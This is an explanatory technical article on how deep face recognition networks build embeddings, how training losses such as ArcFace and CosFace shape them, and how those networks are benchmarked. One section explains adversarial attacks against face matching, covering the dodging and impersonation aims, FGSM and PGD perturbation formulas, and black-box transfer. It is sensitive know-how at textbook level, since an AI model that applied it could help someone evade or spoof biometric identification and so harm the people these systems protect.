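# Deep face embeddings and their vulnerability to adversarial inputs

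## How face recognition networks match photographs, and what an adversarial input is

Face recognition automatically matches photographs of faces by identity. People use it to unlock their phones, and border gates use it to compare travellers with their passport photographs. Nearly all current systems use a deep neural network to turn each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings of two photographs should be similar if they show the same person and different if they don't.

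These networks make very few mistakes on ordinary photographs. But an attacker can make them miss an enrolled person or accept a stranger through pixel changes too small to notice. Training pulls the embeddings of each person's photographs together and pushes those of different people apart. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the networks harder to fool, makes them easier to fool, or has little effect.

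### From photograph to match

*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) divides face recognition into two phases. During enrolment, the system stores a reference for each person. During recognition, it compares a new photograph with the stored references. Photographs go through much the same steps in both phases.

A detector first finds the face and puts a box around it. Alignment software then locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotates and scales the picture until they sit in standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an early and influential face network, from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of its errors.

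The aligned picture is small, often 112 by 112 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, so the network takes in 37,632 numbers and typically outputs 512.

A convolutional network computes the embedding in layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of numbers (three by three, say), and slides every filter across the picture. At each position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and, in the simplest design, replaces a negative total with zero. This produces a new picture for each filter, bright wherever the local pattern resembles the filter, and the next layer applies its own filters to those pictures. Early filters respond to edges and patches of colour. Dozens of layers later, a single number can depend on most of the face, and a last step condenses these numbers into the embedding. Training adjusts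 the filters' numbers, called weights, guided by a formula (the loss) that penalises badly placed embeddings. Some newer systems use transformers instead of convolutions. Both types of network amount to one long formula from pixels to embedding, and attackers depend on the fact that this formula can be differentiated.

Most systems scale the embedding to length one, so that every face becomes a point on the surface of a sphere in 512 dimensions. If f(a) and f(b) are the embeddings of photographs a and b, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

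s(a, b) = f(a) · f(b)

The cosine similarity s(a, b) runs from −1 to 1. A system can use straight-line distance instead and get the same results, since ‖f(a) − f(b)‖² = 2 − 2s(a, b).

The stored embedding of an enrolled person is that person's template. The system declares a match when the similarity between a new photograph's embedding and the template reaches the match threshold. The embeddings that meet this threshold form the acceptance region, which on the sphere is a round cap centred on the template.

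The system's owner sets the threshold to suit a policy, and a score can be interpreted only for the algorithm that produced it. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gave the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm gave the pair a score of 6803.72 and another gave it 0.4118, and both scores indicated a strong match.

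### Verification, identification and strangers

Verification compares one photograph with one template, for example to check whether a traveller is the person in the passport. Identification searches a gallery of templates for the person in the photograph. Galleries can be very large, and Kim and colleagues mention a reported database of 50 billion faces.

Kim and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of search. In closed retrieval, the person is known to be in the gallery, and the system only has to rank the candidates. In open search, the person may not be there, so the system must also be able to return no match. Most real uses are open in this sense. They are also open in a second sense, which researchers call open-set recognition, because the people a system enrols are almost never the people whose photographs trained the network.

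Face recognition systems use embeddings so that they can add new people without retraining and reject strangers. A classifier with a fixed list of names produces one score per name and picks the highest. It cannot identify a new employee until someone retrains it, and in its plain form it gives every stranger the name of whichever listed person scores highest. With embeddings, enrolling someone means computing one vector and storing it, and a stranger is a face whose embedding falls in nobody's acceptance region. This requires the network to produce useful embeddings for people who were not in its training data.

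### How often the systems err

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines a rate for each of the two errors a comparison can make. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between two different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that score below it. Raising the threshold shrinks every acceptance region, which lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, so either rate is of little use without the other.

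The two errors also have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches occur even in pristine photographs, mainly between people who look alike, while false non-matches result largely from poor image quality.

Searching is harder than verifying, because a stranger's photograph must score low against every template in the gallery. If each search were a series of independent comparisons, a false match rate of one in a million would produce about 12 false matches when searching for a stranger among 12 million people. (NIST warns that some algorithms work differently.) Limiting false alarms to 3 in 1,000 searches would require a false match rate of about 1 in 4 billion per comparison. Search tests therefore use their own pair of rates: the false positive identification rate, or false alarm rate, and the false negative identification rate, or miss rate.

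NIST runs the main public tests, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), on photographs that developers cannot see in advance. NIST reported that 5% of searches failed in 2010, 4% in 2014, and 0.2% in a later round, where all the top algorithms used convolutional networks. NEC (2025), the Japanese electronics company, reported a 0.07% error rate when searching among 12 million people, and NEC (2026) reported 0.06% in the newer edition of the search test. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French competitor, announced first place in all the mugshot searches, also with a gallery of 12 million. It also said it had cut its errors by more than 40% since its 2025 entry on the harder task of matching border photographs to visa portraits. Kim and colleagues had reported a lowest miss rate of 0.13% on that task.

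As of April 2023, NIST measured these miss rates at a strict threshold that allowed false alarms in at most 0.3% of searches, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*.

Verification is similarly advanced. The trade outlet Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* covered a field of more than 350 algorithms. One that ranked 112th on border photographs had a false non-match rate of about 1.1% at a false match rate of one in a million. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* that, by August 2026, the leading algorithms' results were converging on the more mature benchmarks.

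Performance has not converged across groups of people. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, found that the gaps remained in September. A system normally applies one threshold to everyone, so if the network places members of some group closer together, more of them fall into each other's acceptance regions. In one of NIST's examples, the false alarm rate for East Asian women was about 200 times that for East European women. The gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women, but this explains only a small part of the difference.

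Academic papers mostly use smaller public benchmarks. The best known is Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of news photographs from the web. In the usual test, the network must decide whether each of 6,000 pairs of photographs shows the same person, and half of them do. Kilany and Mahfouz record a rise in accuracy from 97% to above 99.8%, or fewer than 12 errors, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish good networks from one another. It has also always been too small to measure the error rates that matter for security, because 3,000 pairs of different people are too few to distinguish a false match rate of one in a million from one in a hundred thousand.

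Grother said in his talk that face recognition is solved in the sense that a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the gallery contains the person, the stored photograph is not too old, the new one has limited quality problems, and nobody has manipulated the image. He added caveats for twins and attacks. The remaining errors come from very poor images, long-term ageing, children and injuries.

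### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a network err. It is usually a natural photograph with a perturbation so small that a person comparing it with the original notices no difference. Kilany and Mahfouz distinguish adversarial examples from spoofing, in which a person presents a mask or a replayed video to the camera, and from faces that a generative model has partly or wholly redrawn. Accuracy tests use photographs without adversarial perturbations, so a near-perfect score does not measure how vulnerable a network is to them.

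"Small" needs a definition, and researchers supply one with a perturbation budget, written ε. Let x be the original photograph as a list of 37,632 colour values, and let δ be the list of changes to them. Two measures of size are common:

- The l-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8 means that no colour value may move by more than 8 steps out of 255, or about 3% of the range.
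- The l2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. It limits the total and leaves the attacker free to spend it anywhere.

The two norms allow different changes to a picture. Changing every value by 8 gives an l2 norm of about 1,552 and adds faint noise all over the face. An attacker with that l2 budget could instead turn a dozen pixels from pure black to pure white, which would be easy to spot. Both norms are only rough measures of what people can see, but researchers use them because they are easy to compute and compare. Many papers also rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1, which turns the l-infinity budget of 8 into 8/255, or about 0.031, so comparing two results requires knowing the scale each one uses.

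Attackers have one of two aims. In dodging, an enrolled person tries to avoid being matched to their own template. In impersonation, the attacker tries to be matched to someone else's. Kilany and Mahfouz call dodging "obfuscation", and Grother calls it "evasion". Impersonation is generally harder, probably because the attacker has to move their embedding into one particular cap, while dodging only requires moving it out of one, in any direction. At a strict threshold, the target cap would admit perhaps one stranger in a million.

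A single formula covers both. Let r be a reference photograph, the one behind the template under attack. The attacker looks for the δ that solves

maximise σ · ‖f(x + δ) − f(r)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

with every value of x + δ still between 0 and 255. For dodging, r shows the attacker and σ is +1, so the attacker pushes the embedding as far from the template as the budget permits. For impersonation, r shows the other person and σ is −1, which turns the problem into making the distance as small as possible. The attacker does not need the best possible δ. Any δ within the budget will do if it carries the embedding across the threshold.

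### How the gradient solves the problem

The attacker uses the gradient to choose a perturbation, because trying perturbations at random would be hopeless with 37,632 colour values to set. The gradient lists, for each value, how fast the distance would grow if that value rose slightly. Engineers use the same kind of calculation to adjust a network's weights during training, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the photograph.

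The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient once. Write D(x) for the squared distance between f(x) and f(r), and ∇D(x) for its gradient. The altered photograph is

x′ = x + σ · ε · sign(∇D(x))

The sign function keeps only whether each entry in the gradient is positive or negative. To dodge, the attacker raises each colour value by the full ε if raising it increases the distance D, and lowers it by ε if raising it reduces D. To impersonate, the attacker does the reverse. If the network were linear, no other change within the same l-infinity limit would move D further in the intended direction. The predicted change in D is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Each pixel contributes very little, but tens of thousands of contributions add up because they all move D in the same direction.

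A real network's output does not change linearly with the pixel values, so a prediction based on the gradient at the original photograph gets worse as the photograph changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. With a budget of 8, an attacker might move each value by 2, compute the gradient at the new photograph, and repeat this ten or twenty times. If a step takes a value more than 8 away from the original, the method sets it back to the limit, which is the projection in the name. For an l2 budget, the method steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε whenever it is longer. PGD takes more computation than FGSM but usually finds stronger perturbations, so researchers commonly use it to test defences.

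In a dodging attack, if the attacker starts from the photograph that produced the template, the distance is at its minimum of zero and the gradient is also zero, so the method has no direction in which to change the image. Adding a little random noise first avoids this.

All of this assumes that the attacker can compute the gradient, which requires the network's weights. Researchers call this white-box access. Companies seldom publish their weights, as Kilany and Mahfouz point out, so a real attacker will often have only black-box access, with no knowledge of the network's internals. Such an attacker usually computes the perturbation on a different face network whose weights are available, then submits the altered photograph to the target in the hope that it works there too. Success of this kind is called transfer. Kilany and Mahfouz also describe an intermediate case, in which the attacker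 has access to the target long enough to train a second network that generates perturbations, and afterwards needs only the generator.

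## How the training losses group the photographs of each person

The training loss determines where a network places its embeddings. Nearly every loss in face recognition aims to make photographs of one person differ little compared with photographs of different people. The statistician Ronald Fisher turned this aim into a formula in the 1930s.

### Fisher's criterion

Suppose there are photographs of C people, each written as a vector x. Person i has n_i photographs with mean x̄_i, and x̄ is the mean of all the photographs together. Sun, Wang and Tang (2014), in *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification*, write the scatter between people and the scatter within them as

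S_B = Σ_i n_i (x̄_i − x̄)(x̄_i − x̄)ᵀ

S_W = Σ_i Σ_(x of person i) (x − x̄_i)(x − x̄_i)ᵀ

Both are matrices, but along any single direction v each gives one number. The number vᵀS_B v is large if the people's means are far apart in that direction, and vᵀS_W v is large if photographs of the same person are. Fisher's criterion is the ratio of the two:

J(v) = (vᵀ S_B v) / (vᵀ S_W v)

Overall brightness is a poor direction for telling people apart, because it varies about as much among one person's photographs as it does between different people's. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the directions with the highest ratio of variation between people to variation among each person's photographs, and discards the rest.

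In 1997 Belhumeur and colleagues applied LDA to faces under the name Fisherfaces. The best-known earlier method, Eigenfaces, kept the directions in which photographs vary most, whatever the cause, and performed poorly when lighting or expression changed. Kim and colleagues credit Fisherfaces with better results under varying light. But LDA can only form weighted sums of pixel values. When a person turns their head, the nose and eyes land on different pixels, and no fixed weighted sum can undo that. Sun and colleagues argued for deep networks on the grounds that the variation in faces is too far from linear for the older methods.

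### Softmax, and a loss on pairs

The simplest way to train a deep network on faces is to make it a classifier over the people in the training set. Each person j gets a class vector w_j and a number b_j (the bias), which training adjusts along with the network's weights. For a photograph of person y with embedding z, not yet scaled to length one, the softmax loss is

L = −log [ exp(w_y · z + b_y) / Σ_j exp(w_j · z + b_j) ]

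The fraction p_y is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct person. The gradient of this loss moves z towards w_y with strength 1 − p_y and away from every other class vector w_j with strength p_j. After training, engineers discard the class vectors and keep the network.

Once p_y is close to 1, both forces nearly vanish, wherever z is. Two photographs of one person can therefore stay far apart as long as each is on the right side of every boundary. Wen, Zhang and colleagues showed this in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition* by training a network with a two-number embedding on handwritten digits. The ten classes were separate but widely spread. This spread is a problem for face recognition systems because they have to compare photographs of people outside the training set directly. It would be harmless if the network only had to name people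 it was trained on.

Sun and colleagues mended this with a second loss, now usually called the contrastive loss, which acts on pairs of photographs. For embeddings f_i and f_j it is

½ ‖f_i − f_j‖² if the photographs show the same person

½ max(0, m − ‖f_i − f_j‖)² if they show different people

The contrastive loss pulls together the embeddings of photographs of the same person, however far apart they are. It pushes apart the embeddings of different people only when they are closer than the margin m. DeepID2 was trained on photographs of 8,192 celebrities to minimize the sum of the softmax loss and λ times the contrastive loss.

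Sun and colleagues then varied λ and measured the scatter matrices from Fisher's criterion. With λ = 0 (softmax alone), both the means of different people and the photographs of each person were widely spread. At λ = 0.05, the scatter within people shrank while the scatter between them remained varied. With the contrastive loss alone, the groups became even tighter, but their centres began to merge and accuracy fell sharply. They attribute this to each pair involving only one or two people, whereas softmax compares each photograph with thousands of people at once. The full system, which combined many embeddings from different patches of the face, reached 99.15% accuracy on LFW.

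### Triplets

In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) dropped the classifier. They also objected to the contrastive loss because it draws all of a person's photographs towards a single point, which they considered unnecessary as long as each photograph is closer to that person's other photographs than to anyone else's.

Their triplet loss takes an anchor photograph a, another photograph p of the same person (the positive) and a photograph n of someone else (the negative):

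L = max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α)

FaceNet scales its 128-number embeddings to length one, so the squared distances between them range from 0 to 4. Each training triplet contains an anchor photograph a, a photograph p of the same person, and a photograph n of someone else. The loss moves p towards a and n away from a until the squared distance from a to n exceeds that from a to p by the margin α, which is 0.2. After that, the triplet contributes nothing to the loss, so the person's photographs can remain somewhat spread out.

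Choosing triplets is difficult. A training set of half a million photographs with about 46 per person, which is small by current standards, contains on the order of ten trillion triplets. Most already satisfy the condition and have no effect on training. Schroff and colleagues therefore searched for hard triplets inside each batch of about 1,800 photographs. They used every pair of photographs of the same person and looked for a negative close to the anchor in each pair.

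Taking the closest negative could make the network collapse early in training, so that every photograph got the same embedding. If all embeddings coincide, both distances are zero and each triplet has a loss of exactly 0.2. A triplet whose negative is closer than its positive has a loss above 0.2, so if training uses only such triplets, collapsing lowers the loss. Schroff and colleagues avoided this with "semi-hard" negatives, which are further from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin.

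FaceNet reached 99.63% accuracy on LFW after training on 100 to 200 million photographs of about 8 million people. Schroff and colleagues did not compare their triplet loss with the contrastive loss under the same conditions. Later work did, and found little difference between the triplet loss and softmax combined with the contrastive loss (see the table below).

### Centre loss

Wen and colleagues wanted tight groups without the search for pairs or triplets. Their centre loss keeps a running centre c_j for each person and penalises the distance of each photograph from its own centre:

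L = L_softmax + (λ/2) Σ_i ‖z_i − c_(y_i)‖²

Here y_i is the person in photograph i. At each step, the method moves each centre part of the way towards the mean of that person's photographs in the current batch, because recomputing every centre from the whole training set would be too slow.

The centre loss pulls each embedding toward the centre for that person but does not push different people's embeddings apart. Used alone, it can be minimised by shrinking all embeddings and centres to zero, so it needs the softmax loss to keep people separate. Adding the centre loss to softmax with λ = 0.003 raised LFW accuracy from 97.37% to 99.28%, reducing the errors in 6,000 pairs from about 158 to 43. Training took 14 hours, compared with 22 for the same network with softmax and the contrastive loss.

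The centre loss had two weaknesses. Keeping a good centre for every person gets harder as training sets grow to hundreds of thousands of people. The centre loss also measures straight-line distance, whereas Liu, Wen and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *SphereFace* that the softmax loss separates classes by angle. They considered the two losses a bad match and set out to build the margin into the softmax loss.

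### Softmax on the sphere

The dot product in the softmax loss can be written w_j · z = ‖w_j‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_j, where θ_j is the angle between the embedding and the class vector. Recognition uses only the angle, but training can also lower the loss by changing the lengths. If a photograph is already on the right side of the boundaries, making z longer raises p_y without bringing its direction any closer to that of its class vector. *L2-constrained Softmax Loss for Discriminative Face Verification* (Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa, 2017) reports that softmax training does lengthen the embeddings of easy photographs, and that it neglects the hard ones.

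The remedy is to fix the lengths. SphereFace set every class vector to length one and every bias to zero. Ranjan and colleagues fixed the length of the embeddings. Doing both, and multiplying by a constant s, gives the normalised softmax loss:

L = −log [ exp(s cos θ_y) / (exp(s cos θ_y) + Σ_(j≠y) exp(s cos θ_j)) ]

The scale s (a fixed number, unrelated to the similarity s(a, b) of two photographs) is needed because a cosine cannot exceed 1. Take 10,575 people, the number in the widely used CASIA-WebFace training set. With s = 1, a photograph lying exactly on its own class vector and at right angles to all the others would still get a probability of only e/(e + 10,574), about 0.03%. The loss could never become small. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, derived the smallest scale at which a perfectly placed photograph can reach a probability P:

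s ≥ ((C − 1)/C) · log [ (C − 1)P / (1 − P) ]

For 10,575 people and P = 0.99, this comes to about 14; Wang and colleagues used 64. A larger scale also concentrates the loss on the closest rivals. At s = 64, a rival whose cosine is 0.1 lower than another's counts for about 1/600 as much. But the scale can be too large. *Crystal Loss and Quality Pooling for Unconstrained Face Verification and Recognition* (2018) reports that a network that learns its own scale settles on a high one, which relaxes the constraint, and that a lower fixed value gives better accuracy.

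The gains in accuracy came from adding a margin to the loss, not from normalising alone. In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) trained the same network with plain softmax and with normalised softmax, and normalising lowered accuracy on pairs of frontal and profile photographs from 94.39% to 89.79%. When the scale factor is large, the loss falls close to zero once a photograph matches the correct person slightly better than it matches anyone else.

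### Three margins

The three well-known margin losses each reduce one term in the normalised softmax loss, the cosine for the photograph's own class. The photograph's embedding then has to be closer to its class vector to get the same loss.

SphereFace multiplies the angle by m, replacing cos θ_y with cos(mθ_y). Liu and colleagues wanted the two most different photographs of one person to be more alike than the two most similar photographs of different people. To calculate how large m must be for two people, let their class vectors be an angle φ apart and consider embeddings in the plane of those vectors.

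- On the side facing the rival, θ₂ = φ − θ₁, so the condition mθ₁ < θ₂ gives θ₁ < φ/(m + 1).
- On the far side, θ₂ = φ + θ₁, so the same condition gives θ₁ < φ/(m − 1).

A group can therefore be at most φ/(m + 1) + φ/(m − 1) = 2mφ/(m² − 1) wide, and the gap between the two groups is φ(m − 1)/(m + 1). The width is smaller than the gap when 2m < (m − 1)², which means m > 2 + √3, or about 3.7. SphereFace requires m to be a whole number, so m must be at least 4.

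That requirement is hard to meet at the start of training, when the angles are near 90°. The function cos(mθ) also starts rising again once mθ passes 180°, so Liu and colleagues had to replace it with a piecewise function that keeps falling. Training was unstable unless a large proportion of plain softmax loss was mixed in, and according to Deng and colleagues the softmax then dominated the result. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) later acknowledged the instability in *SphereFace Revived* and proposed a steadier variant, SphereFace-R. Another drawback is that the margin is smallest between people who look alike, because it is proportional to the angle.

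CosFace instead subtracts a constant margin m from the cosine, replacing cos θ_y with cos θ_y − m. The formula is simple, and training does not require an additional plain softmax loss. Wang and colleagues tested margins from 0 upwards. Accuracy was lowest at 0 and levelled off at 0.35, and training failed to converge above 0.45.

ArcFace adds a constant to the angle:

L = −log [ exp(s cos(θ_y + m)) / (exp(s cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ_(j≠y) exp(s cos θ_j)) ]

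Deng and colleagues set s = 64 and the margin m = 0.5 radians, or about 28.6°. On the sphere, an angle is the same as a distance along the surface, so ArcFace's margin has the same width everywhere. The expression cos(m₁θ_y + m₂) − m₃ covers all three losses. SphereFace uses m₁, ArcFace uses m₂ and CosFace uses m₃.

Wang and colleagues collected results for most of these losses, using the same 64-layer network design trained on CASIA-WebFace. In the MegaFace test, a model must find the right photograph among a million photographs of other people.

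| Training loss | LFW accuracy | MegaFace: right person ranked first | MegaFace: same-person pairs accepted at a false match rate of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.88% | 54.85% | 65.92% |
| Softmax + contrastive | 98.78% | 65.21% | 78.86% |
| Triplet | 98.70% | 64.79% | 78.32% |
| Softmax + centre | 99.05% | 65.49% | 80.14% |
| SphereFace | 99.42% | 72.72% | 85.56% |
| CosFace | 99.33% | 77.11% | 89.88% |

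Any loss that tightens the groups scores about ten points higher than softmax on MegaFace's ranking test, and angular margins add roughly another ten. The absolute scores are too low because many MegaFace photographs carried the wrong name. When Deng and colleagues corrected the labels, the ranking score of an ArcFace network trained on the same data rose from 77.50% to 91.75%. Using a margin matters much more than choosing between CosFace and ArcFace, which scored 95.44% and 95.56% in Deng and colleagues' comparison on pairs of frontal and profile photographs.

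### A worked example

If a photograph's embedding is 40° from the correct person's class vector and 60° from another person's, the cosines are 0.766 and 0.5, so the photograph is on the correct side of the boundary between the two classes.

Under plain softmax, with class vectors of length one and no biases, the loss depends on how long the embedding is. At length 1 it is

−log [ exp(0.766) / (exp(0.766) + exp(0.5)) ] = 0.57

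At length 10, the two exponents become 7.66 and 5, and the loss is 0.07. At length 64, the loss is 0.00000004. The embedding still points in the same direction, but the loss is so close to zero that training has almost nothing left to correct.

Under ArcFace with s = 64 and m = 0.5, the angle to the right person counts as 40° + 28.6° = 68.6°, whose cosine is 0.364. The exponents are 64 × 0.364 = 23.3 for the right person and 64 × 0.5 = 32 for the wrong one:

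−log [ exp(23.3) / (exp(23.3) + exp(32)) ] = 8.70

The loss is high even though the photograph is correctly classified, so training pulls the photograph strongly towards its class vector. At 31.4° from that vector, the two exponents are equal and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.24 at 30° and 0.003 at 25°. With its rival 60° away, the photograph therefore has to come within about 25° of its class vector before the pull becomes negligible. CosFace with a margin of 0.35 would give a loss of 5.38 at the original 40°.

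### The angles after training

In a real training set, the loss never quite pulls all of a person's embeddings together. Deng and colleagues trained the same network with several losses. Two of these add a term to normalised softmax. One term penalises the angle between a photograph's embedding and its own class vector, and the other rewards larger angles between class vectors. For each network, they measured the average angle on the training photographs from each embedding to the centre of its own class, and from each class centre to the nearest other centre. The table lists the second angle divided by the first, a crude version of Fisher's ratio, beside each network's accuracy on frontal and profile pairs.

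| Training loss | Angle to own centre | Angle to nearest other centre | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised softmax | 50.50° | 59.23° | 1.17 | 89.79% |
| With penalty on closeness of class vectors | 52.74° | 62.40° | 1.18 | 90.67% |
| Triplet | 41.19° | 50.23° | 1.22 | 91.90% |
| With penalty on angle to own class vector | 17.50° | 24.07° | 1.38 | 93.81% |
| ArcFace | 38.45° | 65.83° | 1.71 | 95.56% |

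Ranking the five networks by the ratio gives exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, and this also holds on a test of photographs taken years apart. On LFW, where all five score between 98.5% and 99.6%, two of them swap places. Neither angle alone gives the order of accuracy. The penalty on the angle between an embedding and its own class vector produced by far the tightest groups, but it also moved the groups closer to each other. Five networks are a small sample, but the pattern is what Fisher's criterion would predict.

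For people outside the training data, the improvement was smaller, and the margin mostly made groups tighter without moving them much further apart. On LFW, ArcFace reduced the average angle to each person's own centre from 33.97° to 28.05°, while the angle to the nearest other centre barely changed, from 65.60° to 66.55°. The LFW groups may look tighter than they are, because LFW has only one photograph of most of its people, and a single photograph is its own centre.

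### What current models train with

A fixed margin is the same for a sharp portrait and an unrecognisable blur, and forcing the blur close to its class vector can train the network to rely on something other than the face. Two later losses, MagFace (2021) and AdaFace (2022), adapt to image quality, which they estimate from the length of the embedding before scaling. Normalised softmax had discarded this length. MagFace varies the margin with the length and adds a term that encourages longer embeddings for better photographs. AdaFace adjusts its margin so that unrecognisable photographs have less influence on training.

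Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that softmax losses with margins produced most of the best published results, and named ArcFace, AdaFace and UniFace (2023). UniFace also requires one similarity threshold to separate same-person pairs from different-person pairs. Contrastive losses are now used mainly alongside a margin loss. This account is based on open research models, because the companies that lead NIST's tests in 2026 seldom publish what they train with.

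Transformers have changed the network more than the loss. A vision transformer cuts the face into patches and lets every patch influence every other from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small area. Kim and colleagues report that transformers are slightly more accurate on some tests when the training set is very large, but need more data and more artificial variation in it, and that convolutional networks remain competitive. In their survey, the best result on IJB-C, a test with uncontrolled photographs and video frames, came from UniTSFace, which accepted 97.99% of same-person pairs at a false match rate of one in ten thousand. It used a loss that compares photographs directly with one another and was trained on 42 million photographs of 2 million people. A transformer trained on 12 million photographs reached 97.82%. The best result from half a million photographs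 was 89.84%, so the amount of data matters at least as much as refinements to the loss.

### Neural collapse

If a classifier keeps training after it has stopped making errors on its training data, its embeddings often approach one particular arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, observed this in three types of convolutional network on seven image collections, none of them of faces, and named it neural collapse. Write μ_c for the mean embedding of class c, and μ for the mean of all the embeddings. Neural collapse consists of four properties:

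1. **The classes shrink to points.** The covariance of embeddings around their own class mean goes to zero: Σ_W → 0.
2. **The class means form a simplex.** The vectors μ_c − μ become equally long, and the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
3. **The class vectors line up with the class means.** Up to a common factor, w_c approaches μ_c − μ.
4. **The classifier picks the nearest mean.** For any embedding, the class with the highest score is the one whose mean is closest.

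The first two properties push Fisher's ratio towards infinity. Papyan and colleagues also reported that accuracy on new images and resistance to adversarial examples improved during this phase.

The value −1/(C − 1) is the lowest cosine that C vectors can all have with one another. If C vectors of length one all have the same cosine c with one another, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c. Since a squared length cannot be negative, c is at least −1/(C − 1), and it reaches that value only if the vectors sum to zero. Three such vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120° apart. Four point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, about 109.5° apart.

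The C vectors of a simplex span exactly C − 1 dimensions, because the only linear relation among them is that they sum to zero. A triangle, for example, needs two dimensions and a tetrahedron needs three. An embedding of 512 numbers can therefore hold an exact simplex for at most 513 people. CASIA-WebFace has 10,575 people and the largest set in Kim and colleagues' survey has 2 million, so a network with 512-number embeddings cannot reach an exact simplex when trained on either.

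The best arrangements are only partly known when there are too many classes to form a simplex. In *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) studied the range from d + 2 to 2d classes in d dimensions, where the best arrangements keep every pair of class vectors at least 90° apart. One example takes its vectors from the positive and negative directions of the coordinate axes. With 512 dimensions, this works for up to 1,024 people. Beyond 2d classes, some pair must be closer than 90°.

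For larger numbers of classes, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) define a softmax code in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*. It is an arrangement of class vectors on the sphere that makes the smallest distance between any class vector and the nearest weighted average of the others as large as possible. They proved that normalised softmax leads to such a code as the scale s grows without limit, and that under further technical conditions each class still shrinks to a point. The proof assumes that every embedding can move freely on the sphere, so it does not model the network or the pixels. In an experiment with 100 image classes and only 10 dimensions, a real network came close to the predicted arrangement. If the dimension stays fixed and the number of classes keeps growing, the class vectors become evenly distributed over the sphere.

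The directions for different people can still be far apart without forming a simplex. With 10,575 people, a simplex would put every pair just over 90° apart. If 10,575 directions were drawn at random in 512 dimensions, each would be about 80° from its nearest neighbour on average. With 2 million directions, the average would be about 77°.

When the angles between class vectors are unequal, some pairs of classes are closer than others, and which classes end up close together is not random. Jiang and colleagues trained a network with a two-number embedding on cars, trucks, cats and dogs. The best arrangement of the four class vectors is a square, and in all five runs cats and dogs ended up at neighbouring corners. When the researchers fixed cats and dogs at opposite corners, accuracy was 89.95%, compared with about 92% for the other two layouts. Training probably also places people who look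 alike close together. In Deng and colleagues' ArcFace network, the nearest class vectors were 71.61° apart on average, closer than random directions would be.

Face networks are much further from collapse within each person's group of photographs, where ArcFace left an average angle of 38° even on its training data. It is doubtful that training longer to shrink that angle would help. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows a network whose embeddings collapsed on the training images but not on new images of the same classes. In several settings, including transfer to new tasks, more collapse in training was associated with worse results. A face network has to place people who were not in its training data, and neither the loss nor the theory of collapse determines where their embeddings go.

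## Where the decision boundary lies, in training and in use

A face network has different decision boundaries in training and in use. The training boundary lies between the class vectors of people in the training set, and the margin losses shift it. After training, engineers discard the class vectors, and a match depends only on whether an embedding falls inside the acceptance region around a template. The geometry of that region helps explain why an attacker can easily fool a network that almost never confuses two people by accident.

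### The boundary in training

Take two people with class vectors w₁ and w₂, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the angles between these and the embedding z of some photograph. Plain softmax gives the photograph to whichever person scores higher, so its boundary is

(w₁ − w₂) · z + b₁ − b₂ = 0

With the biases at zero, this becomes ‖w₁‖ cos θ₁ = ‖w₂‖ cos θ₂. Wang and colleagues note that this boundary depends on the lengths of the class vectors, which cosine similarity does not use. Suppose the class vectors are 72° apart, about the average for nearest neighbours in the ArcFace network that Deng and colleagues measured, and w₁ is twice as long as w₂. On the arc between them, the boundary is then 61° from w₁ and 11° from w₂. A photograph of person 1 could lie 50° from w₁ and 22° from w₂, and softmax would still classify it correctly.

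Normalised softmax removes the lengths and puts the boundary halfway, at 36°. A margin loss has two boundaries, one for each person's photographs, because the margin always lowers the score of the photograph's own class. The table gives the boundary for person 1, and swapping θ₁ and θ₂ gives the one for person 2.

| Loss | Boundary for photographs of person 1 | Its distance from w₁ on the arc towards w₂ | Gap between the two boundaries |
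|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised softmax | cos θ₁ = cos θ₂ | 36.0° | 0° |
| SphereFace, m = 4 | cos 4θ₁ = cos θ₂ | 14.4° | 43.2° |
| CosFace, m = 0.35 | cos θ₁ − 0.35 = cos θ₂ | 18.7° | 34.6° |
| ArcFace, m = 0.5 | cos(θ₁ + 0.5) = cos θ₂ | 21.7° | 28.6° |

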